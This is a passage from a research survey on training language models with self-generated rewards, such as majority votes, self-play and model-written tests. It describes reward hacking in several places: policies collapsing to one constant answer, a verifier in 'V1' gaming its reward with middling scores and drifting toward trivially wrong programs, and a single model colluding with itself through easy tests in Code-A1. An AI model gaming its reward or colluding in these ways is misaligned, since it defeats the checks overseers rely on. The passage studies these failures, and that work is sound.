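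Outside code, *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) uses metamorphic relations as a GRPO reward for reasoning about rules. Some changes to a question, such as new wording or an irrelevant detail, should not affect the answer, while others should. The reward covers both kinds, so a policy that always gives the same answer satisfies only the first. The counting task also needs both kinds, since a program that always returns 0 passes the shuffling check but fails the check that adds a copy of n to the list. In *NormWorlds-CF*, however, solver-checked labels specify which changes should affect the answer, so the policy never has to determine this.

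## Training experiments: majority agreement as the reward

When majority agreement is the training reward, each vote changes the model that produces the answers for the next vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, the version that most later studies build on. It trains a model on test questions without their answers and rewards the model for giving its own most common answer to each question.

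### How the reward works

For each question, the policy writes a set of responses and software extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the label, even if it has fewer than half the votes. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO.

The experiments tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives pass@1 before and after training on that set's questions.

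| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 32.3 is the AMC score after training, from 23.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training produced large gains on mathematics but small or no gains on GPQA. The trained models also did better than the original model's majority vote, which is surprising because that vote supplied the first labels.

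### One step with a wrong majority

Suppose the policy has to answer the counting task directly, for the list [3, 5, 5, 8] and n = 5. Five of its eight responses give 1, the misread count, and three give 3, the correct one. The vote makes 1 the label. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

wrong responses: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77

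correct responses: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29

The update makes the misreading more likely, so it is also more likely to win the next vote. In the earlier example, a misreading with a 60% chance of appearing in each sample won the majority vote among 11 samples about 75% of the time. At 70%, it would win about 92% of the time.

Wrong responses win the vote only if they give the same answer. If the five wrong responses had all been different, the three correct ones would have won, each with an advantage of +1.29, compared with −0.77 for each of the others.

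### A wrong majority or an unlucky sample

A vote can go wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour a less likely one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the sampled vote differs from the most likely answer. Then:

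chance of a wrong label = B + (1 − 2B)V

This equals V if the most likely answer is right and 1 − V if it is wrong. V shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows, so more responses make the label more likely to be right in the first case and more likely to be wrong in the second.

Detecting a wrong majority generally takes outside evidence, so Wang and colleagues' method addresses only unlucky samples, by making more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

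During training, the two kinds of error mix, because an unlucky vote changes the answer probabilities for the next vote. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how training settles on one answer. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as locked in when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 locked-in questions.

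In the simplest version of their theory, each answer has its own adjustable score. If the top two start with a small gap g between their scores, the runner-up wins with this probability:

P(Y > g / (σ√η))

Here Y is a standard normal variable, η is the size of the training step, and σ measures the noise in the votes. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. A step a quarter as large would, by the formula, double the threshold and cut that rate to about 15%. Smaller steps make the initial favourite more likely to win, which helps only if it is correct.

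In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update to a trailing answer can also move the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training. Their forecasts of which answers would win were more accurate than those of a statistical model that they had refitted to the actual outcomes.

### Losing correct minority answers

Average scores can hide the questions on which a model settles on a wrong answer during training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems through TTRL with three small models. Before training, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems. Training reduced accuracy on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. This comparison somewhat understates the gains, because the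 0.7% excludes improvements on problems that a model could already sometimes solve.

The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama 3.2 3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average score still rose from 43.9 to 52.1, because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve.

Among the Llama problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer was initially the majority answer about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never was. Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, can serve as a warning sign without an answer key. It rose while the majority answers were still unsettled and fell as they became fixed, before the drop in test accuracy became visible.

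Their remedy reduces the reward while a label is unstable, gives a small reward to answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. Compared with TTRL, it raised Llama's average over four benchmarks from 24.1 to 29.2 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.3 to 45.5. These rules help minority answers last longer in training, whether those answers are right or wrong.

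### When agreement rises and accuracy collapses

A policy can also match the majority every time by giving the same answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three collections of mathematics problems, using 32 responses per problem, and measured accuracy on separate contest problems. For each collection, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy. For two of them, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers.

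On the third collection, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model trained with correct answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the agreement reward jumped, and the trained model's output probabilities moved sharply away from the original's. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Longer training on one of the other collections led to a similar collapse.

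Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, when performance peaks. Finding that peak requires a small set of problems with known answers, so this remedy also relies on an anchor.

The results also depend on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models trained on very few examples, on noisy labels, and on rewards derived from their own outputs. Qwen models improved on mathematics and science in all three settings, which the researchers attribute to the models' earlier training on related material. Llama models tended to reach a high training reward quickly without improving much on other questions. For example, when trained on eight correctly labelled mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B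 took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

A Llama base model did better in all three settings after further pre-training on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Success with Qwen on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that rewarding majority agreement will work for models or subjects without such preparation.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The worked step above treats one question in isolation, but a training update combines many questions and changes parameters they all share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this is why majority-vote training often works despite its wrong labels. In the Qwen3 models they measured, with 64 to 128 questions per update, less than 0.4% of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own contribution, and the rest came from the other questions.

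Each question contributes a gradient, a direction in which to move the parameters. If B gradients have typical length s and an average alignment ρ between pairs, their sum has this squared length:

B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

The sum of gradients that share a direction grows roughly in proportion to B, while the sum of unrelated gradients grows only with √B because they partly cancel. The same arithmetic limits the value of correlated tests. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 for correct labels on questions with a correct majority, and almost none for the errors that majority voting introduced.

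Suppose 30% of questions have wrong labels and every gradient has the same length. With 256 questions per update, the combined error is about 21% as long as the correct update if the errors are unrelated, and 35% if they align with each other as much as the correct gradients do. With 2,560 questions, the combined error falls to 7% if the errors are unrelated, but only to 31% if they align.

To test this, the researchers compared the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. A cosine of 1 means a reward moves the model in the same direction as correct labels would, and a negative cosine means it moves the model away from that direction. The researchers corrected the cosines for sampling noise, so the values can slightly exceed 1.

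| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, flipped by response length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Correct labels, flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

If each reward has a 20% chance of being flipped at random, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its normal length. Flipping the same share of rewards by a common rule makes the update point in the wrong direction. The experiment supports the distinction between random and systematic errors in Gupta and Joshi's survey, and shows how the difference arises.

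Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of label. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which they had kept out of training. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on other questions had evidently improved the model's answers to these.

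Wilson and colleagues' results look more favourable than Lin and colleagues' partly because the conditions differ. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same benchmark questions, while Wilson and colleagues made a short run through a large collection and tested on different problems. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worse when training revisits the same questions, or when many questions provoke the same misconception. For example, a policy might misread "at most n" throughout a set of programming problems. The resulting errors would point in the same direction, so a larger batch would not cancel them.

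Even in this favourable setting, correct labels did better in the end. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct labels. The gains for single responses were much closer, at 23.7 and 26.2 points respectively. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more often. The errors also accumulated slightly faster across steps than unrelated errors would. The training runs covered only one model.

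Taking votes from a frozen copy of the original model would turn agreement into an anchor. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from such a copy produced far less of the correct update than fresh votes did, even though they were nearly as accurate.

### Self-play with and without a filter

In self-play, the model also writes the questions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the function will print. GRPO trains both roles together.

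The solver's reward is based on either execution or agreement. The execution-based reward depends on whether a prediction matches the program's actual output. The agreement reward is the share of the 16 predictions that match the one being graded. In the earlier example with five wrong responses and three correct ones, each wrong response would get 0.625 and each correct one 0.375, instead of 1 and 0. GRPO's scaling turns either pair of rewards into the same advantages, +0.77 and −1.29.

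The proposer earns more for tasks that the solver gets wrong. To compute this reward, the solver's answers are compared with the program's actual output if the proposer is grounded, and with the output the proposer claimed if it is ungrounded.

A filter controls which tasks enter training. When it is on, each program is run twice, and the task enters only if both runs succeed and give the same output. When it is off, any task in a readable format enters. Pu and colleagues also built a twin task in a small language of 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The table gives accuracy after training; before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the twin task.

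| Filter | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | grounded | execution | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | grounded | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | ungrounded | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | grounded | execution | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | ungrounded | execution | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | grounded | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | ungrounded | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

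With the filter on, the agreement reward did almost as well as the execution reward. With it off, accuracy fell to nearly zero in every Python run. Solvers trained on agreement converged on shared wrong answers, and within about 200 steps they earned nearly the full reward with almost no correct predictions. Solvers trained on execution failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, for example through the order of items in a set, so the recorded output was no longer a reliable label. In the twin task, where outputs can't vary, solvers trained on execution stayed near their starting accuracy.

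Grounding the proposer made the agreement-trained solver collapse faster on Python. Pu and colleagues explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver's predictions converge more easily. Because the reward does not depend on correctness, this easier convergence only speeds up the collapse.

This explanation is plausible but not settled. The same proposer did no harm with the filter on, and elsewhere Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. On the twin task, the unfiltered run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, against 0.18 for the ungrounded one, although final scores don't measure how fast training collapses.

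With the ungrounded proposer and the agreement reward, the researchers then admitted some of the rejected tasks. Admitting 5% of them raised the gap between the solver's reward and its true training accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on validation tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was 0.651 at 20% and dropped to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of task stayed near its starting level at 40%, so it did not reveal the collapse.

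Another run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under a strict filter. Oddly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, though individual runs may vary considerably.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their filter is a modest anchor because it depends on a Python interpreter that training can't change. It establishes that a question has one stable answer, but not what that answer is. Its drawback is that late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool.

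The filter would do less for programs written from an English description, which can be misread. If the description says "at most n", a function that counts only values below n is wrong, but it would pass the filter because it runs without error and gives the same output twice. Output prediction avoids this problem because the code itself defines the right answer. A later section covers misreadings that running the code doesn't reveal.

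### Agreement among written programs

Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than writing programs. Zuo et al., Shafayat et al., Lin et al. and Wilson et al. trained mainly on mathematics, Hwang et al. used multiple-choice questions, and Rahman et al. used mathematics, science and graph problems. Pu et al. trained on output prediction. They also tested their Python models on code generation, where the filtered runs improved and the unfiltered runs collapsed, but they had not rewarded any of those models for agreement among programs it wrote.

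In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs without an answer key, but they rewarded confidence instead of agreement. The reward was higher when the model assigned high probabilities to its own words. On LiveCodeBench, the best of the four confidence rewards reached 16.6% after 30 steps and then stalled or declined, and the worst had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Training with real tests gave 15.4% at step 100 and improved steadily. By step 100, the confidence rewards had shortened the average response from about 7,300 tokens (word fragments) to about 1,000 or fewer.

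Jin and colleagues note that agreement is harder to define for programs than for mathematics, because two correct programs can look completely different. A system could run the programs and compare their outputs, as CodeT and its successors do for selection, but the result would then depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose five of eight programs implement "at most n" incorrectly and the other three are correct. On a list without n, all eight agree and every advantage is zero. On a list with n, the incorrect programs are the majority, so they get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones get −1.29, as before. Only the inputs that could expose the mistake would therefore train the policy, and they would reinforce the mistake.

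Majority voting also causes trouble when a problem has several right answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most variants of TTRL still depend on how often an answer occurs. In the contest problem that asks for two numbers, the second divisible by the first, (1, 7) and (2, 8) are both right. If five programs print the first pair and three print the second, a majority vote penalises three correct programs.

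## Training experiments: human-written tests mixed with model-written ones

When many of the policy's programs make the same mistake, a vote among them can't distinguish it from a correct answer, but a single human-written test that triggers the mistake can expose it. Most problems come with only a few such tests, so researchers combine them with model-written ones. Some systems use both kinds to compute the coder's reward. Others give no reward to a program that fails any human-written test. Systems can also use the human-written tests to label sampled programs as right or wrong, then reward model-written tests that agree with those labels.

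### Weighing one kind of test against the other

Suppose the counting task has three human tests and 20 model-written ones. Two of the human tests have n in the list. Of the model-written tests, 12 use lists without n, and the other eight expect the misread count. A program that counts only values below n passes one human test and all 20 model-written ones. The correct program passes all three human tests but only 12 of the 20. If the human tests have a share w of the reward, then:

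reward = w × (share of human tests passed) + (1 − w) × (share of model-written tests passed)

| Human share w | Misread program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.13 (all 23 tests count equally) | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The correct program earns more only if the human tests determine more than 37.5% of the reward (w > 0.375). If every test counts equally, their share is only 13%. To exceed the threshold, each human test would have to count more than four times as much as a model-written one.

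GRPO makes this threshold abrupt because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap in rewards. In a group of three correct and five misread programs, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.29 at w = 0.38 and −1.29 at w = 0.37. Other kinds of programs in the group would make the change more gradual.

The correct program scores higher only if w, the weight on the human tests, exceeds m / (h + m), where h is the correct program's lead on the human tests and m is the misread program's lead on the model-written ones. Nobody can calculate m without knowing which program is right, and m varies from problem to problem, so a weight that works on average can still fail on particular phrases.

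If none of the human tests has n in the list, no value of w makes the correct program score higher than the misread one. Both programs pass all three human tests, so the misread program earns 1 and the correct one earns 0.6 + 0.4w. They tie only at w = 1.

### Human tests as a condition

Making the human tests a condition for reward removes the need to choose w. The misread program earns 0 and the correct one earns 0.6, and adding a thousand more misread tests wouldn't change the order as long as the correct program still passed some tests. If no human test has n in the list, both programs meet the condition and the misread one earns more, 1 to 0.6.

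Requiring a program to pass every human test before it earns any reward also has drawbacks. On a hard problem, every sampled program may fail some human test, in which case all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing. A single wrong human test would also exclude every correct program, so the error rates in the later section on audits matter more here than in a weighted mix.

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) mixes human-written and model-written tests without training the model. It keeps a population of programs and a population of tests, revises both over several generations, and tracks the probability that each program or test is correct. These probabilities start at 20%, except for the one to three worked examples in the problem statement, whose probability starts near 100% and never changes. A program that fails one of these examples gets an infinite penalty. Passing one divides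 the program's odds of being correct by β, the assumed chance that a wrong program passes a valid test. With β = 0.2, one pass would raise a program from 20% to about 56%, before any damping that BACE can apply to its updates.

The examples also affect how BACE judges the model-written tests. BACE first uses the examples to update each program's credibility, then judges the tests by the programs that remain credible. If its settings assign wrong programs a higher probability of passing broken tests than valid tests, a test loses credibility when a discredited program passes it. An example with n in the list would therefore discredit the misread program and then the eight tests that share its mistake.

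On recent LiveCodeBench problems, BACE beat CodeSIM, a system that avoids model-written tests altogether. BACE led by about 5 points when both systems used the same open model (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or GPT-OSS-120B) and by 2.5 points when both used GPT-5-Mini. AgentCoder, which assumes model-written tests are correct, did worse with GPT-OSS-120B than asking the model directly for a program. This fits the CodeT result in which a filter based on one trusted example beat hundreds of model-written tests on competition problems, though neither experiment trained the model.

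### CURE: labels that grade the tests

In CURE, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, and the dataset supplies ground-truth tests. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. The method therefore depends on those tests, although, as Wang and colleagues say, it needs no ground-truth code.

To reward the tests, Wang and colleagues start from the average lead per test that a correct program has over a wrong one:

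μ = θy(1 − θ1) − (1 − θy)θ0

As before, θy is the share of tests that are correct, θ1 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and θ0 is the chance that it passes a wrong test. With enough tests, the correct program almost always wins if μ is positive and almost always loses if μ is negative. The threshold μ = 0 is the same as CoSPlay's, written differently. For the 20 model-written tests above, μ is −0.4, so adding more tests of the same kind would make the misread program more likely to win.

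CURE estimates each test's contribution to μ from the sampled programs. It counts a program as correct if it passes every ground-truth test and as wrong otherwise. The reward for a test is then:

- the number of wrong programs that fail it, if every correct program passes it;
- minus the number of wrong programs that pass it, if any correct program fails it.

(The formula as printed takes a product over all the programs instead of only the correct ones, which would remove the positive part whenever any program was wrong. The version here follows the paper's explanation.)

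This example uses four programs for the counting task. A and B are correct, C has the misreading, and D always returns 0. The list is [3, 5, 5, 8] unless stated otherwise.

| Model-written test | Programs that pass | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| n = 5, expected output 3 | A, B | +2 |
| n = 5, expected output 1 | C | −1 |
| n = 6, expected output 3 | A, B, C | +1 |
| Empty list, expected output 0 | A, B, C, D | 0 |

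The test that shares C's misreading gets the lowest reward, and the test that everything passes gets zero. A simpler reward of 1 whenever all the correct programs pass would give the empty-list test as much as the most demanding test. When Wang and colleagues tried this simpler reward on a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward.

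Training Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems raised the accuracy of the tests they wrote by an average of 37.8 points and their one-attempt coding accuracy by 5.3 points. On Codeforces problems, the larger model's test accuracy went from 20.7% to 82.3%, while its coding accuracy went from 7.3% to 12.1%.

Wang and colleagues also used a trained 4-billion-parameter tester to supply the reward for training a 14-billion-parameter model. Over 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. This suggests that some of what a tester learns from human-written tests remains useful in a new training run, at least a short one.

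### CoVer: how much a test reveals

CURE's all-or-nothing labels are a problem early in training, when almost no program passes every ground-truth test. CoVer, Nunez and Najafirad's method, instead gives each program a grade y, the share of ground-truth tests it passes, and uses this grade as the coder's reward.

The reward for a model-written test is the mutual information between its results and the grades, which measures how much knowing whether a program passed the test tells you about its grade:

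I = sum of P(e, y) × ln[P(e, y) / (P(e) × P(y))]

Here e is pass or fail, and the sum runs over every combination of result and grade. Mutual information can be as high for a test that only bad programs pass as for one that only good programs pass. CoVer therefore gives a test 0 unless the covariance is positive, which means that the programs that pass have a higher average grade than the whole group.

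On the three human tests from the start of this section, A and B each get a grade of 1, C gets 1/3, and D gets 0 (assuming no correct answer is 0). The average grade is 0.58.

| Model-written test | Average grade of programs that pass | Mutual information | CoVer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5, expected output 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| n = 5, expected output 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0 |
| n = 6, expected output 3 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
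| Empty list, expected output 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The misread test is as informative as the test with n = 6, and it would receive the same reward without the sign check.

Both methods depend on the human tests triggering the mistake. If none of them has n in the list, C gets the same grade as A and B. CURE's rewards for the four tests become 0, 0, +1 and 0. CoVer's become 0.22, 0.08, 0.56 and 0, and since the average is 0.22, GRPO favours only the test with n = 6. A test loses credit for separating programs with equal grades on the human tests, so training would push the test writer away from lists that contain n, which are the inputs that could expose the misreading. This still harms the coder less than a weighted mix would, because A, B and C all earn the same reward.

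### What produced CoVer's gains

CoVer raised average pass@1 over five benchmarks from 30.2 to 35.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (+5.8 points) and from 35.8 to 42.9 for the 14-billion-parameter one (+7.1). Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.9 points. Repeat training runs of the two Qwen models differed by 0.6 and 0.35 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gains.

Part of the difference could come from how the models were evaluated. The scores of the untrained Qwen models match those in the CURE paper to the decimal on all five benchmarks, although the two papers describe evaluation sets of different sizes for two of them. That suggests Nunez and Najafirad reused the earlier figures. Comparisons between their own training runs avoid this problem:

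| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Coder only, graded on ground-truth tests | 33.5 |
| With a tester, simple pass reward | 33.9 |
| With a tester, no removal of redundant tests | 34.3 |
| With a tester, all-or-nothing grades | 34.8 |
| Full CoVer | 35.9 |

Ordinary training on the ground-truth tests accounts for 3.3 of the 5.8 points, and learning to write tests adds 2.4. The full method also used 72 GPU-hours, compared with 46 for the coder alone, and the table has no coder-only run at 72 GPU-hours.

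None of these runs isolates the effect of the anchor, because the coder's reward comes from ground-truth tests in all of them. The simple pass reward might come closest, but the paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, a test earns 1 if all the correct programs pass it, which still requires ground truth. In the appendix, a test earns the share of all sampled programs that pass it, which requires no ground truth. If the appendix is right, removing ground truth from the tester's reward lowered the score by 2.0 points while the coder's reward stayed anchored. Removing it from the coder's reward as well could lower the score far more. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without ground-truth tests to future work.

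The trained tester still misses errors. On held-out problems, 13.2% of the programs that passed all 16 selected tests were incorrect. One program was supposed to copy one list into another but instead made both names refer to the same list, so changing one also changed the other. It passed all 16 model-written tests but failed four of the eight ground-truth tests. The model's tests used only short sequences of operations, and none copied a list, changed one of the two lists and then read the other.

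### Gaming a reward with true labels

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that a model can exploit its reward even when every label is right. Their model writes programs and also verifies them. It verifies by reading two programs for the same problem and scoring each from 1 to 10, without writing tests. The system rescales each score to a value v between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if a program passes all the ground-truth tests and 0 otherwise.

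With a reward of 1 − |v − y|, averaged over the two programs, the verifier learned to give every program a middling score. A score of 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.5, while a confident score of 0 or 1 gets, on average, a reward equal to the verifier's accuracy, so a verifier that starts near chance gains little by giving confident scores. Singh and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward unless v is within 0.2 of the label.

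The other failure arose because one set of parameters produces both the programs and the judgments. When the verifier trained on pairs of wrong programs, the model could raise the verifier's reward by drifting towards empty or trivially wrong programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong. The labels stayed accurate even as the verifier's task became easier. Singh and colleagues now train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

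With both fixes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed the same model trained only to write programs by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Both models had eight samples per problem during training, so this comparison is fairer on compute than CoVer's. But like CoVer's, it measures the value of adding a second role when both models being compared have ground truth.

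### Correct tests and unrealistic bugs

Ground-truth tests determine what counts as correct, but not which tasks the model practises on. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model to put bugs into correct programs and then repair them. The tests came with the dataset and never changed. A bug earned the full reward if the model's repair attempts succeeded sometimes, but not almost always or almost never.

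The model got better at repairing its own bugs, but its performance on realistic bugs rose early and then declined, most clearly on those people had written or edited. Many edits make a test fail without resembling anything a programmer would write, and the reward didn't distinguish these from realistic bugs.

Choi and colleagues took 900 reference bugs in equal numbers from four sources: bugs written by people, model-written programs that people had edited, and unedited errors from two models. They mixed these into the repair training and also gave a reward for new bugs that resembled them. Mixing alone raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to 29.5%, the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%, and the two together raised it to 36.1%.

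They also varied who had supplied the reference bugs. The table gives repair rates on 127 tasks per source, so one task is worth about 0.8 points. (The paper appears to have swapped the averages for the human-only and model-only sets, so the table switches them back.)

| Reference bugs | Average | Written by people | Edited by people | Qwen 7B's errors | gpt-oss-20b's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
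| None | 29.1 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Human sources only | 32.0 | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Model sources only | 34.4 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| All four | 36.1 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

Human references worked best on human-written bugs, but they beat the mixed set by only about three tasks. The difference was larger on the models' own errors, where the mixed set did much better than either kind alone. For a training set of bugs, variety seems to matter more than human authorship. This doesn't apply to expected outputs, because the dataset's tests already determined which repairs were correct.

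### How much human evidence is enough

The obvious experiment is to train the same model several times with different values of w and compare the results on held-out tests, but none of these studies does that. One drawback, which a later section discusses, is that a human test used in the reward can no longer be used to measure progress.

Choi and colleagues varied the number of reference bugs. As few as 50 improved the average repair rate, and larger sets improved it further, mostly on the models' errors.

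*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying the amount of ground truth about correctness. One model writes programs and tests, and a selection rule such as CodeT or B4 chooses the group of programs most likely to be correct. Programs in that group receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. A test receives a reward for passing one of the chosen programs and a further reward for failing slightly altered copies of that program. None of these steps uses ground truth.

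With B4 as the selection rule, this raised the coding accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by a relative 14.5%, which would turn 40% into about 46%. But B4's priors are fixed, and the reliability of the programs and tests changes during training, so the rule becomes less accurate. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift. They corrected it by re-estimating the priors from a small set of labelled problems. With as few as ten, the gain rose to 21.6%, close to the result of training with ground truth throughout.

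The result suggests that ground truth for only ten problems can help a lot if it is used to calibrate a rule instead of grading programs directly. However, the labels can only correct average rates, and they don't show which program is right on any of the other training problems. In the earlier version of the counting task, with six programs that misread the task and four correct ones, B4 chose the misread group by a wide margin. Unless the ten labelled problems contained similar shared misreadings, the recalibrated rule would probably make the same choice, and the six misread programs would each earn 1.

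## Training experiments: frozen, separately trained and different-family test writers

Another way to deal with shared misreadings is to change which model writes the tests. The test writer can be a frozen copy of the policy, a separately trained model, or a model from another family.

Freezing the writer stops its tests from drifting towards the policy. If the policy gradually adopts a wrong reading of "at most n", the writer's tests don't shift to match. But any gaps in the tests also remain, and the policy can learn to exploit them. If only 2% of the writer's tests have n in the list, a fixed set of ten tests has an 18% chance of including one. Without one, the policy can keep the misreading for as long as training lasts. If the frozen writer instead produces ten new tests each time the problem comes up, the chance of including one rises to 45% after three times. If the writer never puts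 n in the list, new samples don't help.

A test writer that is trained separately and rewarded for making programs fail no longer benefits from writing easy tests. The writer can still share the policy's misreadings, especially if both models start from the same checkpoint. A writer from another model family might not share them, though this depends on how similar different families' mistakes are.

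### How a model colludes with itself

Suppose one model writes both programs and tests. A program's reward is its pass rate p, and a test's reward is 1 − p. The two always add up to 1, so easy tests bring no overall gain. But a test writer also needs a reward for valid tests, or it could win with wrong ones that nothing passes. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues give validity half the weight, so a valid test earns 0.5 + 0.5(1 − p), and the total becomes:

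p + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − p) = 1 + 0.5p

The total is 1.5 if every program passes and 1 if none does, so a single model would do better overall with easy tests.

GRPO compares programs with programs and tests with tests, so it doesn't maximise this total directly. If eight programs all pass the same easy tests, their advantages are zero. Easy tests are a greater danger when the model reads each program before writing tests for it, because a program that prompts easier tests than the other seven gets a positive advantage without being more correct.

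For this reason, the self-play version in Code-A1 hides the programs from the model while it writes tests. Code-A1 reports no training run in which a single model could see its own code, so the results don't show how much collusion would occur.

### Code-A1's two models

Code-A1 has a coder and a tester, which start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the tester to write tests in a standard format. They then trained both models on 9,688 hard problems from KodCode:

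1. The coder writes eight programs for a problem.
2. The tester reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests for it.
3. A reference solution runs on the test inputs. If the tester's expected output is wrong, the reference solution's output replaces it. The system discards tests that crash or repeat another test in the set.
4. Each program runs on its new tests and on stored tests that earlier programs failed.
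5. GRPO updates both models.

The store of past failures, called the Mistake Book, keeps a count for each test. The count goes up when a program fails the test and down when one passes. The Mistake Book drops a test when its count reaches zero.

Let N be a program's pass rate on new tests, H its pass rate on stored tests, and V the share of the tester's tests that were valid as written, including their expected outputs. The rewards are:

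coder's reward = (H + N) / 2

tester's reward = V / 2 + (H − N + 1) / 4

For the coder, N is an average over all eight sets of tests. If the store has no tests for the problem, the coder's reward is N and the tester's is V / 2 + (1 − N) / 2.

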